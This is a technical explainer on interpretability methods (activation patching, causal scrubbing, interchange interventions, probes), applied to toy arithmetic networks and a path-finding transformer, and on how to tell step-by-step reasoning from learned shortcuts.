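Activation patching tests whether a network uses an activation by replacing it with one from another input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the standard procedure as three runs. The clean run uses the original problem, and the researcher saves its activations. The corrupted run uses a similar problem with a different answer. The patched run repeats the corrupted problem but inserts one activation from the clean run.

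Suppose the corrupted problem is "a=6, b=a+2, c=b+4, c?", where b is 8 and the answer is 12. The researcher patches the vector at the position of the 2 after layer 2, and compares the logits of 9 and 12. Logits are the scores that the network converts into probabilities. With $\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(9) - \mathrm{logit}(12)$, the normalised logit difference is

$$\mathrm{NLD} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

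The score is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the clean result. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and for simplicity both networks have the same logits before patching.

| Run | Logit of 9 | Logit of 12 | LD | NLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 5.0 | 13.0 | −8.0 | 0 |
| Patched, step-by-step network | 13.3 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 0.95 |
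| Patched, adding network | 5.2 | 12.8 | −7.6 | 0.02 |

For the step-by-step network, the calculation is (9.1 + 8.0) / (10.0 + 8.0) = 0.95. After the patch, this network answers 9 even though its input contains a=6. The adding network still answers 12 because the 6 had already reached its question mark position in layer 1, before the patch.

Repeating the patch at every position and layer shows where the difference between the two problems affects the output. In the step-by-step network, the effect is at the position of the 3 after layer 1, at the 2 after layer 2, at the 4 after layer 3, and at the question mark after layer 4. These points form a diagonal line on a plot of positions against layers. In the adding network, the effect is at the question mark from layer 1 onward.

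The choice of measure can change such a map. If we count only the two candidate answers, a patch that moves LD from −8 to −4 raises the probability of 9 from 0.03% to 1.8%, which is easy to overlook, but the same patch gives a normalised logit difference of 0.22. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit differences partly because probabilities can miss components that work against the right answer.

They also recommend corrupting a problem by replacing one token with another, such as the 3 with a 6, instead of adding random noise to the token's vector. Noise can put a network into states it never normally enters. When they looked for the layers where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the peak effect was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement.

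The direction of the patch determines what it tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that inserting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the original was necessary. If a network keeps two usable copies of b, restoring one may be enough to bring back the 9, while corrupting one may not change the answer. Sufficiency also depends on the pair of problems. In the example above, the patch supplies the 5, but the 4 still comes from the corrupted problem.

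The relay network would pass this patching test too. Its vector at the position of the 2 carries the value of a, so restoring the vector changes that value from 6 back to 3 and the answer back to 9. Its map has the same diagonal as the step-by-step network's. Patching shows that something at this position affects the answer, but the two problems differ in both a and b, so the test can't show which of those values matters.

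### Changing the inputs but not the result

Lin and colleagues designed pairs of problems to separate these possibilities. They change the numbers in the early steps in two ways, once so that an intermediate result stays the same and once so that it changes. The running example could have these partners:

| Problem | Value of b | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original: a=3, b=a+2, c=b+4 | 5 | 9 |
| Result-fixed: a=1, b=a+4, c=b+4 | 5 | 9 |
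| Result-changed: a=1, b=a+3, c=b+4 | 4 | 8 |

The researcher runs the original problem and inserts activations from one of its partners. At the position of the 3 after layer 1, both partners supply a 1, so both change the step-by-step network's answer. At the position of the 2 after layer 2, the result-changed partner supplies a 4 in place of the 5, and the answer becomes 8. The result-fixed partner replaces a 5 with a 5, which leaves the answer unchanged. The network has started to rely on b, instead of the particular numbers that produced it, at the place where the result-fixed partner stops affecting the answer but the result-changed partner still does.

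In the relay network, by contrast, patching from the result-fixed partner replaces a 3 with a 1, so the network outputs 1+2+4=7. Neither patch at this position changes the adding network's output. A result-fixed pair is therefore uninformative without a result-changed pair, because patching an activation that the network never uses would also have no effect.

The normalised logit difference can't handle result-fixed pairs. Both problems have the answer 9, so the difference compares the logit of 9 with itself, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Lin and colleagues instead measured how much the patch lowers the logit of the correct answer $r$:

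$$\mathrm{PE} = \frac{\mathrm{Logit}_{\text{clean}}(r) - \mathrm{Logit}_{\text{patched}}(r)}{\mathrm{Logit}_{\text{clean}}(r)}.$$

A drawback of PE is that adding the same constant to every logit changes it but leaves the network's predictions unchanged. However, when Lin and colleagues compared several measures on pairs with different answers, the resulting maps were much the same. They patched blocks of two layers by two tokens because patching single vectors had only marginal effects, so their maps locate an intermediate result less precisely than the idealised example does.

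### Does the whole hypothesis hold?

The tests so far have looked at one value at a time. A fuller hypothesis specifies an algorithm and matches each of its variables to a part of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, test such a hypothesis with interchange interventions. The researcher makes an ordinary patch in the network from a source problem into a base problem, makes the same swap in the algorithm, and checks whether the two outputs agree.

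The original problem can serve as the base and "a=6, b=a+1, c=b+3, c?" as the source, where b is 7. In the algorithm, setting b to 7 and keeping the base's last line gives 7+4=11. This is a strict test because 11 is the answer to neither problem. The step-by-step network should answer 11. The relay network receives a 6 and answers 6+2+4=12, and the adding network still answers 9.

The share of swaps for which network and algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy,

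$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_i\left[\mathbf{1}\left\{\mathrm{out}(\mathcal{L}_i) = \mathrm{out}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\right\}\right],$$

where, as before, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network after intervention $i$ and $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm after the matching one. The adding network agrees with the algorithm only when base and source happen to have the same b, so it should score about 4% on random pairs. If every base were its own source, it would score 100%, because the measure would then reduce to ordinary accuracy. The choice of pairs therefore has a large effect on the score.

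A low score doesn't prove that the algorithm is absent. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that a researcher who tests the wrong correspondence can miss causal structure that is there. For example, the network might store b at the comma after the 2. Or it might spread b across many neurons that also hold other information. For this case, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe a version of the test that re-expresses the vector in new coordinates, swaps only the coordinates thought to hold b, and converts it back.

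Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduces a test that swaps many activations at once, chosen so that the answer should stay the same if the hypothesis is correct. If the hypothesis is that an activation represents b, causal scrubbing replaces it with the activation from a random problem with the same b. If the hypothesis is that an activation is irrelevant, its replacement comes from any random problem. The procedure makes both kinds of replacement, working backwards through the network from the output.

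Brinkmann and colleagues score the result by how much of the network's performance survives:

$$L_{CS} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}.$$

Each $L$ is a loss, the average penalty for giving the correct token too little probability. $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss of a model that assigns every token the same probability, which is ln 50 ≈ 3.91 for a vocabulary of 50 tokens. If the network's normal loss is 0.01 and its scrubbed loss is 0.40, the score is (0.40 − 3.91) / (0.01 − 3.91) = 0.90.

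Under the step-by-step hypothesis, the step-by-step network should score close to 1. The adding network should do very badly, because the numbers it reads directly at the question mark count as irrelevant and the test replaces them with numbers from random problems. It would assign high probability to wrong answers, and its score could fall below zero. A researcher who makes only the first kind of replacement, swapping the vector at the position of the 2 for one with the same b, will miss this failure, because the adding network never uses that vector and its answer stays the same. A test that only swaps supposedly equivalent activations therefore needs a second test in which a swap should change the answer.

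Redwood Research tests the hypothesis that an activation carries no relevant information by replacing it with a real one from another problem. Setting it to zero would instead test whether the network works without it. The network could fail that test even if the hypothesis is true, for instance because later layers may depend on the activation's usual size.

The share of performance recovered tends to fall as hypotheses become more specific. Redwood Research tested three claims about a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. Combining the first claim with one of the others recovered 88% or 84% of performance, depending on which, while combining all three recovered 72%. In a two-layer language model, a simple account of induction heads (heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next) recovered 35%. Allowing for several more routes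 through the network raised this to 86%.

These percentages depend on the baseline, and they are not shares of the behaviour explained. Redwood Research's baseline is the network's loss after shuffling the correct answers, which is higher than the loss from giving every answer equal probability. If the baseline loss were 10 in the example above, the same scrubbed network would score 96% instead of 90%.

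A high score also doesn't guarantee that the hypothesis is correct. If the second line of every problem is "b=a+2", problems with the same b also have the same a, and scrubbing cannot distinguish an activation that represents b from one that represents a. One of the method's creators later said that its main contribution was negative results, which helped persuade the group to stop working on interpretability. The same researcher doubted that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of anything but toy models. Another researcher replied that an account of modular arithmetic in small networks had held up quite well under the test. Their disagreement is mostly about large models, so it is little reason to abandon the method for networks like the ones discussed here.

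### Predicting the pattern in advance

A researcher can also start with several candidate algorithms and work out what each method should show if the network used that algorithm. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) calls these predictions signatures. The networks in the paper predict the order of a few objects after each of a series of reshuffles.

If a network applies one reshuffle per layer, a probe at layer $l$ should be able to read the correct order at a share $l/T$ of the $T$ positions. If it combines neighbouring reshuffles into groups that double in size with each layer, the share should be $2^l/T$. With 16 reshuffles, these shares are 19% and 50% at layer 3. If the network uses a fully parallel algorithm, the share should reach 100% at some fixed layer, however long the series is. Patching can test a second set of predictions, about how quickly the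 early positions stop mattering from one layer to the next. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the one-per-layer algorithm in their networks.

The signatures of the three hypothetical networks, all measured at the position of the 2 after layer 2, are as follows.

| Test | Step-by-step | Relay | Adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for b | Near 100% | Below 100% | About 4% |
| Answer after result-changed patch | 8 | 7 | 9 |
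| Answer after result-fixed patch | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Answer after swapping in b=7 | 11 | 12 | 9 |

Li and colleagues stress that a network must match an algorithm's signature to implement that algorithm, but that a match doesn't prove it does. Suppose a fourth network carries the 3 and the 2 together, without adding them, from the position of the 2 to the position of the 4, and adds all three numbers there. It would give the answers 8, 9 and 11, just as the step-by-step network does, because every patch at the position of the 2 moves both numbers at once. Only the probe could distinguish the two networks, and only because the arithmetic is modulo 23.

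## What did a full dissection of a path-finding network show?

Brinkmann and colleagues applied most of these methods to one trained network and found that it had learned several ways to answer. When the goal is near, the network works out the path one step per layer. When the goal is farther away, it joins pieces of path computed in parallel. In these cases it also relies on a rule of thumb that can pick the next node without locating the goal.

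### The task and the network

Each problem is a binary tree with 16 nodes, so every node has at most two children. The prompt lists the 15 edges and then gives the goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf, a node without children. The network has to output the path from the root to the goal, one node per forward pass.

A smaller tree with the edges R→A, A→B, B→G and R→C is enough to show the mechanism. With R as the root and G as the goal, the prompt is "B→G, A→B, R→C, R→A | G : R", and the correct output is "A, B, G". The only difficult choice is the first one, between A and C. Each edge is two tokens, a source and a target, and each node has a separate token for each role.

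The network has six layers with one attention head each. After training on 150,000 trees with shuffled edge lists, it found the complete path in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. The paper's formula gives about $2 \times 10^{20}$ possible trees, so the network can't have memorised the answers, though it could still have learned a shortcut.

Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) repeated the experiment in *Deductive Logic in Language Models* and found that the original code calculated accuracy from single tokens, although the original paper describes exact matches of whole paths. Scoring whole paths is stricter, because one wrong node makes the path wrong. Maltoni and Ferrara's network of the same size still got 99.9% of whole paths right, so the mistake probably matters little.

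### Climbing from the goal

Every node except the root has exactly one parent, so the path is easy to find by starting at the goal and going up. The network does this at the last position of the prompt, where it has to predict the next node.

In layer 1, the attention head copies each source token into the position of the target token right after it, so the position of "→G" now holds both B and G, and the position of "→B" holds both A and B. The same head also copies the goal, G, into the last position.

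From layer 2 on, the heads act as what Brinkmann and colleagues call deduction heads. A deduction head looks for the edge whose target is the node found most recently, and copies that edge's source:

$$[A]\,[B]\,\ldots\,[B] \rightarrow [A].$$

This is the reverse of an induction head, which copies what came next. In the small tree, the heads at the last position do the following:

| Layer | Reads from | Copies | Nodes now at the last position |
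|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal | G | G |
| 2 | The edge into G | B | G, B |
| 3 | The edge into B | A | G, B, A |
| 4 | The edge into A | R | G, B, A, R |

The chain has now reached R, the current node, so the next node on the path is A. No further climbing is needed, and Brinkmann and colleagues report that the remaining heads stop acting as deduction heads in such cases. After the network outputs A, the next forward pass starts from G again and has one fewer edge to climb.

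With six layers, the head in layer 6 can reach a node five edges above the goal. This limit applies to the distance from the current node to the goal, so on a ten-edge path, only the first five choices are beyond this mechanism.

### Evidence for the climb

Brinkmann and colleagues confirmed the first step with linear probes trained to identify the edge stored at a position. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

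| What the probe reads | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The edge, at its source token | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| The edge, at its target token | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| The goal, at the position that predicts the next node | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The score at the source token stays low because the source comes before the target, and the causal mask blocks information from later tokens.

To test the climb, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is right. They predicted that the head in layer $\ell$ writes the node $\ell - 1$ edges above the goal. In the small tree, the head in layer 3 should write A. It should also write A in another tree with edges A→D and D→H and goal H, because A is again two edges above the goal. Replacing the head's output in one tree with its output in the other should therefore change nothing.

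When the goal was at most five edges away, these swaps preserved close to 100% of the network's performance at every layer. For more distant goals, swaps in the first four layers still preserved performance, but swapping the outputs of the heads in layers 5 and 6 made the network give wrong answers with high confidence. On those problems, the two heads must therefore be doing something other than climbing.

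A head whose output the network ignores would also pass this test. But the attention patterns make that unlikely for the early layers. The head in layer 3 can attend to the edge into B only if B is at the last position, and the head in layer 2 puts it there. So B seems to be an intermediate result that the next step uses. This argument is indirect. Replacing B with a different node and seeing the climb follow a different branch would have been more convincing.

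In the first two layers, Brinkmann and colleagues could read from the weights what each head matches on, and this supports the same account. In later layers, the MLP blocks between the heads made reading the weights impractical, so the evidence there comes from the attention patterns and the swaps. Brinkmann and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the next node from the activations after each layer, and drew the predictions on four example trees. The drawings illustrate the climb well, but four trees are weak evidence by themselves.

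### Goals more than five edges away

Suppose the path is R→A→B→D→E→F→H→G, so G is seven edges below R, and R has a second child, C. As the network climbs from G, the last position holds H after layer 2, F after layer 3, and so on up to B after layer 6. Layer 6 is the last layer, so the network never reaches A and can't choose between A and C.

The network gets further by also climbing from other nodes of the tree at the same time. It does this at positions whose own content it no longer needs, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. These include the commas, the "|" before the goal, and source tokens that layer 1 has already copied elsewhere. In layer 1, a register token copies in a node of the tree, which becomes its subgoal. The deduction heads then climb from the subgoal just as they climb from the real goal at the last position.

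Suppose a register token in the example has E as its subgoal. By the end of layer 4, it holds E, D, B and A, while the last position holds G, H, F and E. The two pieces share E, so if the last position copies in the register's piece in layer 5, it has the whole chain from G up to A with one layer left. Brinkmann and colleagues call this path merging and place it in the last layers of the network.

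The register tokens come before the goal in the prompt, so the causal mask prevents them from using it to choose subgoals. Many of the pieces will therefore be useless for the problem. Across 1,000 trees, each register position mostly picked the same node. For example, position 36 usually picked node 6. It switched to another node if its usual choice was a leaf or appeared later in the prompt. The preference comes from the weights of layer 1, which match each position with particular node names. Since the names are assigned at random, the network in effect starts from arbitrary places in the tree.

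A linear probe could read the expected piece of path from the register tokens after layer 4 with an F1 of 92.82 out of 100. Brinkmann and colleagues used the network's own attention patterns to work out what each register token should contain, and took these as the probe's correct answers. The probe therefore shows only that the register tokens still store the nodes they attended to.

Brinkmann and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the network uses them. They chose trees with long paths and forks, and replaced the register tokens' activations after layer 4 with those from another tree. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away and very little at five. Beyond five edges, it had a large effect on the network's preference for the correct node. I find this the most persuasive result in the paper because the change comes at almost exactly the distance that six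 layers can no longer cover by themselves. The pattern would be hard to explain if the register tokens held only general information about the tree, since such information should matter at short distances too.

How the network merges the pieces is much less clear, and Maltoni and Ferrara also point out that the circuit that does this is still unexplained. The patching results show that the network needs the register tokens, but not how the last position finds the right one among several.

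### Choosing a child that is not a leaf

Patching the register tokens did not remove all of the network's ability to find long paths. Part of the remaining ability comes from a rule that Brinkmann and colleagues call one-step lookahead, which favours children of the current node that have children of their own.

The heads in layers 5 and 6 carry it out from the last position. On long paths, they attend to the target token of every edge except those that start at the current node. Each edge they read raises the logit of its source and lowers the logit of its target. Every node already on the path also lowers its own logit. In the small tree, with R as the current node, the heads skip R→A and R→C and read the other two edges. If we simplify by giving every contribution the same size, the result is as follows.

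| Node | Raised by | Lowered by | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A→B | | +1 |
| B | B→G | A→B | 0 |
| C | | | 0 |
| G | | B→G | −1 |
| R | | Its place on the path | −1 |

The calculation favours A, which is correct, but it never uses the fact that G is the goal. It would favour A just as strongly if the goal were C.

Probes for the children of the current node had an F1 of 0 after layer 4, 47.88 after layer 5 and 98.20 after layer 6. Probes for whether those children are leaves scored 0, 49.71 and 95.76 after the same layers. So the information appears in layers 5 and 6, where the swaps had failed on long paths.

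Brinkmann and colleagues then repeated the scrubbing test, but left intact whatever the last two heads read from target tokens and register tokens, and swapped the rest. This preserved most of the network's performance at all path lengths, which suggests they had found the positions that matter on long paths. But this test exempted lookahead and path merging together, so it can't show how much each contributes.

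### Which mechanism gave the answer?

In the small tree, the climb and the lookahead both lead to A, so a correct answer doesn't show which one produced it. If C had a child, the lookahead would score A and C equally, and only the climb could distinguish them.

At some forks, the lookahead is more than a rough guess. If the goal is more than one edge away, a child that is a leaf can't lead to it, so when one of two children is a leaf, the other is always the right choice. The rule doesn't determine the choice only when both children have children of their own.

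Such forks are less common on long paths because the trees are small. A ten-edge path uses 11 of the 16 nodes, which leaves five for all the side branches, and many of these will be single leaves. Brinkmann and colleagues similarly say that long paths have fewer branches in their data. The rule therefore works best on the problems where the climb needs more layers than the network has. In larger trees with longer side branches, the rule should do much worse, but the climb should work as before for goals within five edges.

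The 99.7% accuracy therefore includes answers from both an algorithm and a heuristic, and does not show the share of each. A more informative test would use only goals more than five edges away and only forks where both children have descendants. The lookahead would help little in these cases, so accuracy would show how well path merging works without it.

By this report's working definition, the network does genuine multi-step reasoning when the goal is at most five edges away, because it computes the nodes in between and seems to use each one to find the next. Beyond five edges, the answer is mixed. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that the network reasons deductively up to a certain depth and then "resorts to simple heuristics". That phrase slightly understates path merging, which also computes real pieces of the path and uses them. They add that their findings don't support the claim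 that transformers have general reasoning abilities.

### Why this network learned the first step

Networks trained in the standard way on path-star graphs never learned to choose the first step. This network learned a similar choice with the same kind of training, even though teacher forcing showed it the earlier nodes of the path here too.

The difference is probably that the trees contain many easier versions of the problem. A path through a tree can have forks at any distance from the goal. A fork one edge above the goal takes very little climbing, and a fork two edges above it takes one more step. Maltoni and Ferrara's network learned the easier cases first. After one pass through the training data, it was much more accurate on nodes near the goal than on distant ones, and by the tenth pass the gap had mostly closed. It also solved the shortest complete paths first. This fits Frydenlund's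 explanation of the path-star failure, that a network needs smaller versions of the task to learn from.

They also tested whether the network needs its depth. A two-layer network without MLP blocks reached only 54% accuracy on root-to-goal paths after 50 passes through the data. It reached 99.7% after two passes when it output the path from goal to root instead, much as reversing the path made the path-star task easy. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proved that even one layer with two heads can learn to output the root-to-goal path if it first writes out the goal-to-root path, which the six-layer network traces internally.

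### How far the findings reach

The most important limit is that Brinkmann and colleagues analysed the network only on edge lists in backward order, which start with the deepest edges and go up level by level to the root. They trained and tested it on shuffled lists, which are almost never in that order. Even for the 16-node tree shape most likely to produce it, only about one shuffle in 676,000 is in backward order. The network's accuracy was therefore measured on almost entirely different problems from those used to work out its mechanism.

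The order of the edges matters because the causal mask lets each position read only itself and earlier positions. In a backward list, the edges above a node come after the edge into it, so only positions near the end can climb far. If the list starts at the root instead, each target token comes after all the edges above it, so all 15 target positions can serve as starting points. Brinkmann and colleagues report preliminary signs of similar mechanisms in other orders, with different register tokens. The basic climb at the last position should be the least affected, since that position can read the whole list however it is ordered.

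Maltoni and Ferrara found that the training data also leaked information about the path. The program that generated the trees first built the path to the goal and then attached the remaining nodes in numerical order, so every child of an off-path node had a higher number than its parent. An edge such as 14→3 therefore means that node 14 is on the path, and a network could learn this without following any edges.

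The leak made a large difference in a version of the task that asks only whether the goal is still reachable after one edge is removed. Trained on yes-or-no answers instead of paths, their network reached 80–90% accuracy on the original trees, but only 50–60%, not far above guessing, after they removed the leak. The network that output whole paths scored 99.9% without the leak, so it can't have depended on the leak. Maltoni and Ferrara say their experiments confirmed the original findings about the mechanism, but they mostly inspected activations and did not repeat the swaps, so their evidence for the causal claims is weaker than their evidence for the accuracy.

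The detailed results also come from a single trained network with one attention head per layer. This makes the network easier to analyse, because only one head in each layer can carry out a step of the climb. Networks with more heads can spread a step over several of them.

### A second network, with many heads

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) dissected a path-finding network in *Circuit explained*. The network is an encoder-decoder transformer, with one stack of layers that processes the whole prompt without a causal mask and another that generates the answer. Each stack has two layers with eight heads per layer.

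The task is to apply a rule shown in one example. If the prompt defines A as red, B as blue and D as pink, and gives "B S D" as "pink blue pink", then the answer to "A S B" is "blue red blue". The network got 94% of 2,000 new problems right.

The network solves them by keeping track of places. In the example, pink belongs to D, which is in third place, and blue belongs to B, which is in first place, so the rule becomes "third, first, third". In the question, A is in first place and B is in third. The network then copies the colours from the third, first and third places, in that order. Tang and colleagues traced each of these steps to particular attention heads. Linear probes for a stored representation of the rule's identity did no better than chance anywhere in the network, so the rule seems to exist only as a list of places to copy from.

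In their main causal test, they exchanged the place information of A and B inside the network, which should change the answer. As predicted, the head that selects the output colour moved its attention from the correct colour to the other one. Random shuffles of the place information did not have this effect. Brinkmann and colleagues relied more on swaps that should leave the answer unchanged, so this test complements theirs.

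But the swap lowered accuracy only to 76%, because other heads do the same job and still supplied the right colour. Removing any single head also made little difference to performance. Such backup is much harder to build into a network with one head per layer. Tang and colleagues also found nearly the same circuit in a second network, which had more layers and fewer heads per layer and solved longer problems, a check that the path-finding study lacks.

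The circuit also has a narrow range, because it depends on the rule's symbol being in second place. When Tang and colleagues wrote "S A B" instead of "A S B", accuracy fell to chance.

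## Which tests separate step-by-step arithmetic from a shortcut?

We can identify a network's method from its answers alone, without the work of dissecting it, if the test includes problems on which the candidate methods give different answers. Arithmetic chains provide such problems because the shortcut of adding up the numbers goes wrong once a line subtracts a variable. Lin and colleagues built their study around this difference.

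The researchers trained 12-layer GPT-2 networks to answer chains of one to five additions and subtractions directly, modulo 23. For each length from two to five steps, the training data contained 25,000 templates, which fix the numbers and operations but not the variable names. They wrote each template with two sets of variable names, because with only one set the network struggled even when familiar templates used new names. Every line after the first uses the variable from the step before, and a quarter of these lines subtract it, as in "z=11-m".

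### Lines in order

When the lines followed the order of the calculation, the network got 100% of new problems right at the lengths it had seen in training. It also got 99% right with six steps and nearly 90% with seven.

Patching supports a step-by-step account. When Lin and colleagues inserted activations from a problem with a different first number, the effect appeared at the end of the first step in the early layers, at the end of the second step in slightly later layers, and so on. The effect faded between the second and third steps if both problems had the same second-step result, but persisted if the results differed. After the second step, the network relied on that step's result and not on the numbers used to compute it.

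The attention-window test supports the same conclusion. Each step takes up six tokens. When each token could attend only to itself and the five before it, the network could no longer solve five-step problems at all. Accuracy recovered quickly once the window reached into the previous step. The network therefore doesn't need the question mark token to attend to all the numbers.

Neither test fully rules out a network that keeps the earlier numbers separate and combines them only at the end. But this becomes less plausible with each extra step, because one position would have to hold more separate numbers.

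### Lines in any order

Lin and colleagues trained another network on the same kind of problem with the lines shuffled. It got every two-step problem right, but only about 40% of five-step problems. A network that works step by step and occasionally makes mistakes would also do worse on longer problems, so the decline doesn't show which method this one uses.

A better clue comes from comparing problems of the same length. In an example from the paper, the first line is "m=16-5" and the last is "b=z+22". The middle line is either "z=m-11" or "z=11-m". Since m is 11, z is 0 and b is 22 in both cases. The shortcut chains the numbers together with the signs in front of them:

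| Middle line | Correct answer | Chained numbers | Shortcut's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| z=m-11 | 22 | 16−5−11+22 = 22 | 22 |
| z=11-m | 22 | 16−5+11+22 = 44 | 21 (44 modulo 23) |

In the second case, the shortcut adds m where it should subtract it, so its total is too high by twice m. Because the modulus, 23, is odd, the total is right only if m is 0. In longer chains, the error is again twice some combination of the numbers. A model that uses only the shortcut should therefore get about 1 in 23 of these problems right (4%), however many variables the chain subtracts.

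The next table compares this prediction with the percentage of correct answers from the network trained on shuffled lines. The test problems here have their lines in order, and each figure comes from 100 problems.

| Problems | No variable subtracted | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 100 | 83 | 35 | | |
| Four steps | 100 | 33 | 8 | 12 | |
| Five steps | 92 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
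| Pure chaining (predicted) | 100 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

On five-step problems, subtracting a single variable lowers accuracy from 92% to 20%. Rarity in training can't explain this drop, because about 42% of five-step problems subtract one variable and only 32% subtract none. The difficulty of subtraction can't explain it either. Lin and colleagues tested the network trained on ordered lines on seven-step problems, which were longer than any in its training data, and it did almost equally well however many variables a problem subtracted.

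The overall score of about 40% is also close to what the shortcut would achieve. Pure chaining would solve about 35% of five-step problems, mostly those in which no variable is subtracted.

*Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports a similar accuracy, 35–40%, for a three-layer transformer on four-step problems, and attributes it to the network generalising only when the premises come in certain orders. That explanation doesn't fit the arithmetic network, which scored 43% with the lines in order, 38% in reverse and 37% in random order. Lin and colleagues count this small difference as further evidence for chaining, since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

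### What chaining leaves unexplained

Pure chaining doesn't fully explain even this network's results. It predicts 4% accuracy on three-step problems with one subtracted variable, but the network scored 83%. The network must have some way of handling a subtracted variable, but one that stops working as the chain gets longer.

Patching experiments on a larger network, with 24 layers, suggest that it used a mixture of methods. The network started from pre-trained weights and was then trained on shuffled lines. On three-step problems without a subtracted variable, changing the first number affected activations only at the positions of numbers and at the output, as chaining predicts. On problems with subtracted variables, the effect also appeared at the position of a variable. The network apparently used the variable's value only where chaining would fail.

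Its accuracy also depended on the amount of training data. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five-step problems with the lines in order.

| Five-step templates in training | No variable subtracted | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 100 | 98 | 99 | 97 | 5 |
| 50,000 | 100 | 99 | 97 | 89 | 25 |
| 500,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 47 |

The last column casts doubt on Lin and colleagues' conclusion that more data doesn't repair the underlying flaw. Only 1 in 256 five-step problems subtracts a variable in all four possible lines, and accuracy on those problems was still rising at the largest amount of data they tried. The collapse in the smaller network is good evidence of a shortcut, but the remaining failures in the larger one could be due to a shortage of examples.

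### Does the ordered network use a shortcut too?

Lin and colleagues go further and argue that the network trained on ordered lines also relies on a fixed pattern. In its problems, the variable in each line always refers to the result of the line before, so the network can apply each operation to the latest result without looking up which variable the line means. They conclude that language models in general use shortcuts for implicit reasoning rather than "true reasoning".

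This treats two abilities as one: finding the right variable and carrying a result from one step to the next. The ordered network may well lack the first, but the patching results are good evidence that it has the second. By the working definition used here, it probably does genuine multi-step reasoning on chains in which each line uses the previous result, but it should not be credited with reasoning about variables in general.

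Adding an irrelevant line would directly test whether a network looks up variables or always uses the latest result. In "a=3, d=8, b=a+2, b?", looking up a gives 5, while using the latest result gives 10. None of the study's problems contains such a line. Training on shuffled lines also tests lookup, but it makes the task harder in other ways, since a line may need a value that appears later, where a causal mask can hide it.

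### The same test on language models from 2024

Lin and colleagues also gave three-step problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, and told them to answer without writing out steps. They kept every intermediate result between 0 and 22 so that the models didn't need modular arithmetic. As the number of subtracted variables rose from none to two, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30%. The other models also got much worse. GPT-4o did better on nine-step chains with no subtracted variables than on three-step chains with two.

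The same questions about apples gave similar results. When the lines were in order, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 98% of the questions correctly with no subtracted variable, 79% with one and 35% with two.

Chaining would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weaker than in the small networks because nobody outside the companies knows how often such problems appeared in the training data, and the researchers could not inspect the two closed models. The results also come from older models. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, a later model, answered 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step factual questions without written steps. According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 45% of a set of fairly easy competition maths problems that way. Neither result shows whether these models still have trouble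 with subtracted variables.

### Choosing problems on which the methods disagree

The value of a test problem depends on how differently the rival methods perform on it:

$$\text{evidence ratio} = \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{step-by-step})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{shortcut})}.$$

If a problem subtracts a variable, a reliable step-by-step network is about 23 times as likely to answer correctly as one that only chains, because pure chaining gets the answer right about 1 time in 23. A few correct answers on such problems are therefore strong evidence against pure chaining. If a problem subtracts no variable, both methods get it right, so no number of correct answers helps decide between them.

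Different shortcuts need different test problems. To guard against memorisation, researchers can keep combinations seen in training out of the test set, as Lin and colleagues did. If the training data included "f=1+2, s=3-f", the test set could not include "a=1+2, b=3-a, c=b+5", because the network could have recalled b and done only the last step. This filter doesn't rule out the chaining shortcut, which works just as well on unfamiliar numbers.

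*Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) uses a more systematic version. Each of eight operations reshuffles 16 symbols in its own random way, and the network has to apply two of them in a row. Training covers 45 of the 64 ordered pairs, and the test uses the other 19. A network that has learned the single operations can combine them to answer the test pairs, but memorised answers to the training pairs don't help.

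A test is even more useful when each method would give a different, specific answer, because a wrong answer is then evidence for a particular shortcut. *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (2024) uses such a test with pairs of four arithmetic operations. Suppose operation 3 adds 5 and operation 4 adds 1, so applying both should add 6. The training data instead give answers for the pair (3, 4) as if it added 2, and they leave out the pair (4, 3). A network that composes the operations will add 6 for the missing pair, while one that ignores the order of the pair will add 2. Networks with larger initial weights were more likely to add 2.

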